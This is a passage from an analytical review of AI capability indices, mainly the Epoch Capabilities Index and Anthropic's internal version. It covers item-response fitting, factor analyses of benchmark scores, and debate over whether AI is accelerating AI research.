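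Linking also assumes that scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the language model would have done. A developer who published only the better half of its results would break this assumption, and the published scores would average 0.8 standard deviations above what the language model's capability predicts. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers' own reports may be selective, and tries to reduce the bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, both of which report results whether they are good or bad.

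### A scale built from 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to 179 language models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, which cover 19 per cent of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources, which do not always test every model in the same way. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, and when a model had been tested in several settings, they kept its highest score.

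Ho and colleagues' logistic curve depends only on slope × (capability − difficulty), so the scores don't fully determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by 10 and divide every slope by 10. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

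The resulting numbers mean nothing by themselves, so Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, defines a language model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people need, that it completes with a given rate of success. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Their fitted formula is

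time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

| Language model | Estimated capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 2 minutes |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

Most single benchmarks predicted the time horizons less well than the combined scale did. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, and the median was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but a high R² is easy to get with so few data points, since only about ten language models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. The combined scale's 0.85 is not very precise either, because there were only roughly 26 language models and Ho and colleagues set aside about 40 per cent of them for validation.

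### Where one number predicts scores badly

In cross-validation, the mean squared error on scores not used in the fit was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. This is accurate enough to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 on most benchmarks, but not to predict which of two similarly capable models will do better on a particular benchmark.

Predictions were better for benchmarks with more scores, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Two benchmarks were exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues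 take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. This interpretation agrees with the "Claudiness" component described in the previous section, but the two findings come from essentially the same data.

The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and its estimates for them have wide error bars. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in that benchmark, was among the most difficult in the 2025 data. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now lists a best score of 100 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4. Refitting with such scores places a benchmark much more accurately, but by then the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems.

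Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks. They estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large (the average p-value was 0.22). With only nine benchmarks in one set and ten in the other, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

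### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The public version of this scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combined nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and the GPT-5.2 page counts 242 language models. In place of WinoGrande, it uses two language models as anchors, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If C is a language model's capability on the original scale, then

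index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In Ho and colleagues' estimates, the two anchors are 0.68 or 0.84 units apart, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. One unit on their scale therefore equals between 24 and 29 index points.

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI replaced its earlier fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch AI made the change because the uncertainty estimates are better justified and language models can be compared directly. The published index is the mean of the plausible values, and the 90 per cent credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. This is the version described earlier that uses a beta distribution and includes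 a language model only if it has at least four mid-range scores.

The two anchors have no uncertainty because the formula above fixes their scores. Every other interval describes a position relative to the anchors. If the plausible values for the distance between the anchors vary by 5 per cent, the score of a language model at 170 moves by about one point, and the scores of its neighbours move in the same direction. Language models at the top of the index therefore share part of their uncertainty, and this shared part has little effect on their ranking.

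Most language models can now run at several levels of reasoning effort. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the study behind the four-ability version in the previous section, points out that Epoch AI publishes one value per language model, based on its best score on each benchmark. This favours models tested in many settings. If a score varies by 2 points from run to run by chance alone, the best of five runs will on average be 2.3 points too high. The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, so the published value may reflect a combination of settings that a user would never choose.

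### The current leaders

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, GPT-6 Astra had shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and that no later system had led for much more than three months. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 language models when OpenAI released it in December 2025. It later ranked 44th of 242, tied with eight others at a score of 155.

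Small gaps between leading models are weak evidence of a difference in capability. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that probability implies a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. The models' 90 per cent intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.3, so the two intervals must overlap heavily.

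Overlapping intervals do not always mean that the order is in doubt, though. GPT-6 Astra has a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to a gap of 3.3 standard deviations, so the intervals would only just touch. In practice they may overlap, because the two estimates share the errors that come from the anchors, and shared errors widen the intervals without making the order less certain. The probability is therefore a better guide than the intervals to which of two systems is ahead.

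Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, more than the roughly 3 points by which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2's uncertainty is similar to theirs, its interval does not overlap with GPT-6 Astra's. But a newly released language model often has results on fewer benchmarks, which would widen its interval.

A language model's score can also change when the model itself hasn't, because Epoch AI refits everything together when new results arrive. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is 3 points below its later score. Switching to the Bayesian procedure shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

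Lee also shows that a general score can hide differences between subjects. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. It was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, the subject a programmer would care about most.

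Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on how Epoch AI clips perfect scores. Clipping them at 99.99 per cent would be as reasonable as clipping them at 99.9. But if a language model got a perfect score where it was expected to score 90 per cent, switching to the higher cutoff would pull its estimated capability up about as strongly as an extra 20 points on a benchmark where it was expected to score 50. The problem grows as leading models reach perfect scores on more benchmarks.

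### Order is firmer than distance

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This property comes from the choice of curve and not from the scores. Take a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1. Instead of capability C and difficulty D, an analyst could use A = exp(C) and B = exp(D), and the logistic curve would become

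expected score = A / (A + B)

| Language model | C | A | Expected score by either formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Second | 1 | 2.7 | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 7.4 | 73% |
| Fourth | 3 | 20.1 | 88% |

The four language models are equally spaced in the C column, but in the A column the gap between the last two is more than seven times the gap between the first two. The two formulas predict identical scores, so no benchmark result could give a reason to prefer one column over the other. The argument for C is convenience, since every benchmark then has a curve of the same shape, only shifted and stretched.

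Curves that do make different predictions can be hard to tell apart too. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The mean squared error in cross-validation was 0.0095 for the straight line and 0.0098 for the logistic curve. But on the logistic curve, improving from 75 to 95 per cent on a benchmark takes 1.7 times as much added capability as improving from 50 to 75 per cent, while on the straight line it takes only 0.8 times as much.

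A score of 95 per cent ranks above 75 on both curves, and switching from C to A never changes the order of two language models. The order does depend somewhat on the curve, because different curves give different weight to scores near 0 and 100 per cent. As in the earlier example of E and F, this mostly affects language models with similar overall results.

An outside measure could give the distances more meaning. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Equal steps on the index would then correspond to equal ratios of task length, at least for tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to forecasts that rely on this conversion. At an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons calculated from the index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as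 Google's. Some gap is expected because everyday work is messier than a benchmark task, but one this large means the conversion should not be used to predict how long a job a language model can do inside a company.

### Measuring the speed of progress

Because one scale covers several years, Ho and colleagues could measure how fast the best score was rising. From 2023 it rose by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The estimate changed little when they left out random sets of benchmarks. By the formula above, a rise of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so at this rate the horizon doubles about every four months.

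They also used the scale to estimate progress in training methods. Within a family of language models trained in the same way, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. At a fixed amount of compute, the best systems gained 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This figure is very uncertain, since it depends on three families of Meta's LLaMA models with four members each, and estimates of the factor ranged from 1 to 50.

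To look for acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the fit placed in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units per year before that date and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 is close to the acceleration on the public index mentioned earlier.

The method often finds accelerations that are not there. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant speed, it wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 54 per cent under some conditions. They recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look. In their plain-language summary, they write that the method can reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, but they do not mention the false alarms.

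Slopes also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that capability C rises steadily from 0 to 3 over three years. On the A scale, growth averages 3.2 units a year in the first two years and 12.7 in the third, which looks like a fourfold acceleration. A sudden change of speed is less sensitive to the scale, because converting to any smoothly related scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the breakpoint by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But there are rarely enough record-setting language models close to the breakpoint to measure those slopes, so analysts average over months or years.

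Other measures are therefore useful as a check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, in which language models have five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. However, it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which was too little to rule out a change.

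### Anthropic's index and a decision about risk

Anthropic uses its own version of the index to help judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 language models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few language models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the public ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

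Anthropic included only its language models that set a new record for the company. It fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Across three choices of breakpoint, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, gives the slopes behind those two figures:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
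|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the choice of breakpoint matters only for the later slope. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos Preview, so an error of 3 points in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope by 18 points a year. In the outside analysis, the gap between the two systems, estimated by eye from Anthropic's chart, is about 8 points, which would give a slope of 48 points a year and a ratio of about 3. Anthropic says that the error bars for Mythos Preview are large because it has few benchmarks hard enough to measure such a strong system precisely.

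Even the lowest ratio was close to the threshold of 2, and the highest was more than twice as large. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI and a slope cannot show causes. It gave four reasons:

- Staff who had worked on the gains attributed them to human research.
- The slope reflects help from earlier language models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to its own development.
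- Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress would less than double.
- Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

Anthropic calls the first of these its most direct evidence but the hardest to support in public, because the details are confidential. It held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The third reason is also open to dispute. The outside analysis cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which is not far below the threshold. Anthropic estimated that the gain needed was roughly ten times what its staff had reported.

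Later results made the jump look less like the start of a new trend. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. According to its system card, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the earlier trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The outside analysis concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Opus 4.7 is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic must have developed most of it before Mythos Preview could help with the work.

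Critics also asked whether the jump came from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public index, although it was above trend on Anthropic's. At least one of these estimates, by Naam, is not an independent measurement, because it converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Anthropic reports that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed whole groups of benchmarks, but it still names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty.

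METR made a more thorough check in the autumn, with staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the analyst's choices matter at least as much as the statistical error. This is much better evidence of an acceleration than the figures in the April card, because it uses a year of data after the breakpoint instead of two months.

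The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included language models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its systems less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. On the public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train language models to reason at length. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same change in training, made later. That would explain both accelerations, whereas nobody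 attributes OpenAI's to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches the data well. A jump could come from one larger language model, whereas sustained faster growth is what one would expect if AI were speeding up research. With so few record-setting systems, the index cannot yet settle which description is right.

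Outsiders cannot settle it either, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had removed confidential information that could help other developers. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July language models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

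## Checking the general factor against size, release date and held-out benchmarks

Larger and newer language models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, so a general factor could be measuring only a model's size or release date. Two studies have tested this. Kearns adjusted benchmark scores for parameter count, and an analysis of the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard adjusted them for release date. Both also predicted scores on benchmarks withheld from the factor model.

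### How much of the overlap follows size

Kearns argues that earlier factors were often proxies for model size. As evidence, he notes that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and that size explains 25 per cent of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. The usual factor models leave out size because psychologists developed them for people, who have no comparable design parameter.

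He used the scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks described earlier. The language models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The rank correlation between pairs of subtasks averages 0.64. It is as high as 0.93 for two subtasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, and as low as 0.11 between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is telling the truth.

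To remove the effect of size, Kearns fitted a logistic curve with a guessing floor to each subtask, using the logarithm of the parameter count in place of ability. Size explained 12 to 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the subtask. He then correlated the residuals, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

If size explains a share s of the variance in each of two subtasks, removing it reduces their correlation from 0.64 to (0.64 − s)/(1 − s). This equals 0.48 when s is 0.31, which is well within the range that Kearns found. By this rough calculation, size accounts for about 0.31 of the original correlation, and the remaining 0.33, roughly half of what the subtasks have in common, is unrelated to parameter count.

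The largest eigenvalue also fell, from 11.70 to 9.34, but remained far larger than the others. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the adjustment and six after.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns then built size into the factor model itself. His structured capabilities model has two equations:

capability = w × log(parameters) + residual

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error

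The transformed score is the logit corrected for guessing. There are five capabilities, each with its own coefficient w on the natural logarithm of parameter count. If w is 0.5 for a capability, a language model with ten times as many parameters has an expected capability 1.15 units higher (0.5 × ln 10). Two language models of the same size can still differ in capability because of the residual.

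This differs from correlating residuals because the capability still includes the part that size predicts. The statistical model only separates that part from the rest.

To see what each change contributed, Kearns fitted four versions, all with five factors. Their RMSEA values were:

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.0876 | 0.0894 |
| Corrected logits | 0.0623 | 0.0679 |

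Adding size makes the fit slightly worse on either scale. The version with size has a harder job, because it must also reproduce the 19 correlations between size and the subtasks, and it has only five extra coefficients to do so. The other measures for the two logit versions are:

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 |
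| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 |

Kearns bases his case on the last two rows. The AIC and BIC measure how probable a statistical model makes the observed scores, with a penalty for each parameter, and lower values are better. Adding size lowers the AIC by 3,295, which he takes as evidence that the version with size explains the data better.

But that version also uses an extra fact about every language model. Any outside variable that predicts benchmark scores well enough, such as release date or average user rating, would lower both criteria. The improvement confirms that size predicts scores, which was already clear, but it cannot show that a general factor is an artefact of size.

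### The dominant factor splits before size enters

In the plain factor model of raw scores, one dominant factor accounts for 72 per cent of the common variance and has the largest loadings on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The full structured model spreads the common variance much more evenly across factors. Kearns concludes that including model size shows the dominant factor is "illusory".

However, the full model differs from the plain one in two ways, since it uses both logits and size. The version with logits but no size separates the two:

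| | Raw scores, no size | Logits, no size | Logits with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factor | 72% | 41% | 41% |
| Next-largest factor | 16% | 37% | 36% |

Both logit versions also have a third factor, which explains 14 per cent of the variance. The dominant factor split when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding model size then changed almost nothing. He reports that the two versions are similar, but his conclusion does not take this into account.

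The split does not remove the influence of size either. In the structured model, size explains 38, 55 and 42 per cent of the variance in the three main factors. Even if nothing else connected the first two, their shared dependence on size would make them correlate at about 0.46. Kearns allows his factors to correlate, so those correlations can still contain a general factor that no longer appears in the list of shares.

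The original dominant factor is also a poor proxy for size. Size explains 47 per cent of its variance, so among language models with the same number of parameters, its standard deviation is still about 73 per cent of that in the whole sample.

Kearns interprets the three factors as capabilities that appear one after another as language models grow. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers reasoning and recognizing sarcasm, and the third covers keeping track of a situation over several steps. This is plausible, but a single ability could produce a similar sequence if the subtasks differ in difficulty. Most language models score close to chance on the hard subtasks, while the same few strong models score higher, so scores on those subtasks correlate with one another.

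### Predicting a withheld subtask

Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one subtask at a time and estimating five capabilities from the other 18. He used the language models in the bottom 80 per cent on the withheld subtask to estimate how its scores depend on those capabilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20 per cent. This test is demanding because the scores to be predicted are higher than those used to make the predictions.

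He compared his method with PCA, following Ruan and colleagues, and with size alone. The errors below are mean squared errors on the transformed scale, averaged over the 19 subtasks.

| Method | Bottom 80% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Size alone does far worse than either method that uses other benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the scores contain shared information beyond parameter count.

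The advantage over PCA is much less certain. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but one subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70 per cent of the total gap. Without it, the average error would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for PCA. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Both methods predicted the same scores, so comparing them subtask by subtask is more appropriate. That comparison gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

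The methods also received different inputs. PCA used raw scores, following Ruan and colleagues' procedure, whereas the structured model used logits. Both predicted logits, so the transformation could explain some or all of the difference in their results. PCA on the same logits would be a fairer comparison.

### Release date on a 2026 leaderboard

The July 2026 analysis used newer and stronger language models than Kearns did, and its author specified the tests in advance. It covers 421 configurations, which are language models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis ran all twelve benchmarks itself with the same software, so developers could not report only their better results. Only 96 configurations have scores on every benchmark.

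Four of the benchmarks are "economic", in that they imitate paid work. GDPval consists of professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 involves work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether an agent can serve a customer while following a company's rules. The author wanted to know whether these four measure something that the academic benchmarks miss. The plan contained four hypotheses, the second of them in two parts:

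| Hypothesis | Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Adjusting for date shrinks the factor's share | Drop of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, to 59.6% | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis supports a separate factor | Only one factor retained | No |
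| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero | Error lower by 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Yes, with linear methods |

To adjust for date, the author fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The drop of 14.9 points fell just short of the criterion, but its 95 per cent interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one twice as large as the criterion required.

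The result also depends on what counts as a test-taker. The plan called for one row per language model, which gives a drop of 24.1 points, enough to meet the 15-point criterion. The author instead made configurations the main unit, disclosed the change and reported the hypothesis as unmet. The author also acknowledges that the criterion came from a misreading of Kearns. The dominant factor's share there fell from 72 to 41 per cent with the change to logits, but the author had attributed the fall to adjusting for size.

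The author's computer recorded the plan 59 minutes before it saved the leaderboard data, but the author deposited the plan publicly only afterwards, so its timing is less certain than if it had been formally preregistered.

When the author extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one, at between 0.50 and 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which the author had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82, and AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, at 0.69. The factor also had a correlation of 0.67 with at least one of the other two. It is therefore less specific to economic tasks than the name "economic" suggests.

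### What the first factor's share leaves out

The figure of 74.5 per cent probably understates how much the twelve benchmarks have in common. It comes from a three-factor solution with sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, for a total of 10.45. The correlation matrix's largest eigenvalue is 9.53 and the next is only 0.91, so an axis at right angles to the main direction of variation can account for at most about 0.91. The second factor, at 2.34, must therefore include part of that main direction.

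This can happen because maximum likelihood orders its unrotated axes by how much variance they explain relative to the unique variance, so a benchmark with very little unique variance can pull the first axis towards itself. If the first axis followed the main direction, it would explain between 83 and 91 per cent of the common variance.

Comparisons between shares are therefore unreliable. On the 58 language models with known training compute, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Adjusting for both must remove at least as much variance from every benchmark as adjusting for date alone, so a change in the share does not measure how much variance the adjustment removed. This holds even if date and compute split the variance they both explain, as the paper suggests.

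This also helps to explain an apparent contradiction between the two studies. Converting scores to logits lowered the largest factor's share from 72 to 41 per cent in Kearns's data but raised it from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent in the July data. These percentages measure different things, because Kearns divided the common variance among correlated factors, while the July analysis used unrotated factors. In the July data, a better-placed axis could have had a share of up to 91 per cent on the raw scores, so much of the increase may come from a change in the axis.

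The transformation can also raise or lower the correlations themselves. On CritPt, a set of very hard physics problems in the July data, most language models score close to zero and a few score much higher. The relation between such a benchmark and an easier one is strongly curved, and taking logits makes it straighter, which tends to raise the correlation. Kearns also corrected for guessing, which tends to lower correlations by magnifying the noise in low scores. Comparing the largest eigenvalue before and after the transformation in both data sets would show the net effect, because rotation does not change eigenvalues.

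### One index against several factors

For the prediction test, the author left out one benchmark at a time and divided the 96 configurations into five groups. The procedure estimated the factors from four of the groups, learned how to predict the omitted benchmark from them, and then predicted the scores in the fifth. Unlike Kearns's test, this mostly involves predicting scores within the range already seen. Averaged over the four economic benchmarks, the results were:

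| Predictors | Typical error, in standard deviations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and size | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| First rotated factor alone | 0.950 | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |

The plain mean predicts a held-out benchmark about as well as we would expect from a single general factor. The twelve benchmarks have an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.79. If every pair correlated at that value, the mean of eleven benchmarks would predict the twelfth with an R² of 0.77.

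The mean predicts well, but the first factor explains only 11 per cent of the variance because of how the author calculated the factor scores. The factors correlate with one another after rotation, and the usual formula accounts for this by multiplying by the table of factor correlations. The prediction step omits that multiplication, so the score for the first factor is roughly the part of it that the other factors cannot predict, which leaves out most of the general ability.

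Suppose there are two factors that correlate at 0.7. Apart from its scale, the score for the first becomes

first factor − 0.7 × second factor

A language model one unit above average on both factors scores 0.3, while a model one unit above average on only the first scores 1.0. This score shares 15 per cent of its variance with the sum of the two factors, whereas the first factor shares 85 per cent. The low R² in the table is therefore not evidence against a general factor.

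A linear regression on all three scores can recombine them, so very little is lost. Together they predict slightly better than the mean, reducing the mean squared error from 0.225 to 0.188 (the difference of 0.037 in the table of hypotheses). The improvement appeared on all four economic benchmarks, although the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero. With one row per language model, the improvement was almost the same, at 0.038.

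This regression was ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients. Elastic net, a related linear method, gave almost the same improvement. With methods based on decision trees, the three factors instead increased the squared error, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting, several times as much as they reduced it under ridge regression. The author notes that these methods predicted less well overall and that 96 configurations are few for them. The form of the factor scores probably contributed too. A decision tree splits the data on one variable at a time, and the factor scores spread the general level of ability over three columns, while the mean keeps it in one.

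Using several factors therefore has a real but small advantage for linear prediction in these data. The advantage also appeared on the other eight benchmarks, where it averaged 0.048, so it is not specific to economic ones. When the author withheld one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, and Terminal-Bench Hard could still be used to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1. Testing whether economic benchmarks add something new would require withholding all of them together or comparing them with performance in actual work.

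### How a weak factor can improve predictions

Parallel analysis retained only one factor in the July data, yet three factors predicted better than one index. These findings are compatible because the two methods set very different thresholds. The first factor was dominant, as in Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests, and left little variance for a second. To be retained, the second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57, or 64 per cent of the remaining variance.

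A much weaker pattern can still improve prediction. For example, if twelve benchmarks each load at 0.90 on a general factor, any two correlate at 0.81. If two of them also require command-line skills and therefore correlate at 0.91, the second eigenvalue is only 0.27, far below the threshold. But giving one of the two its own weight when predicting the other, instead of averaging it with the remaining ten, lowers the squared error from 0.19 to 0.14, or by about a quarter.

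A structural test of this kind can therefore support the claim that one factor dominates, but it is weak evidence that nothing else matters. The author recommends reporting both tests for any new benchmark. A benchmark that passes only the predictive test would share something beyond general ability with the existing benchmarks, but would not need its own factor.

The number of factors also matters less for prediction than for interpretation. In the July data, the improvement over one index was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. Most of the useful information was in the first four factors, although parallel analysis would have kept only one.

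### Does adjustment remove a nuisance or ability itself?

A general factor might correlate with model size for two reasons. Size might raise scores without making a language model more able, for instance if larger models are better at memorising leaked answers. In that case, adjusting for size removes a distortion. Size might also make a model more able, because a larger network can learn more from its training, and then adjusting for size removes part of what the factor is supposed to measure.

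Age plays a similar role in children's test scores. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate strongly in a group aged 6 to 16, largely because older children have learned more of both. Adjusting for age makes sense when comparing a child with others of the same age, but it doesn't mean that the 16-year-olds' larger vocabulary is illusory.

Leaderboard data cannot separate these effects, since nobody assigned sizes or release dates to the language models at random. A controlled experiment comes closer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used language models trained on 25 different mixtures of data at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. With checkpoints saved during training, this gave 6,612 test-takers, which answered 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They estimated ability from individual questions, using the probability that a language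 model assigns to the correct answer. For a given mixture of training data, they found that

ability = a × log(training compute) + b

The training mixture is the same at every size, so a change in the data cannot explain the rise. The result supports treating size as a cause of ability and not merely as a nuisance variable, at least for small language models on these benchmarks. The values of a and b depend on the training data, so two language models with the same compute can differ in ability.

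Truong and colleagues used the equation to predict which mixture would work best at 1 billion parameters, with only 50 questions per benchmark. Their method matched the best conventional one on ARC and MMLU and beat the alternatives on four other benchmarks. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, they found no reliable trend. They attribute this to questions that are too similar in difficulty and slope to measure differences in ability well.

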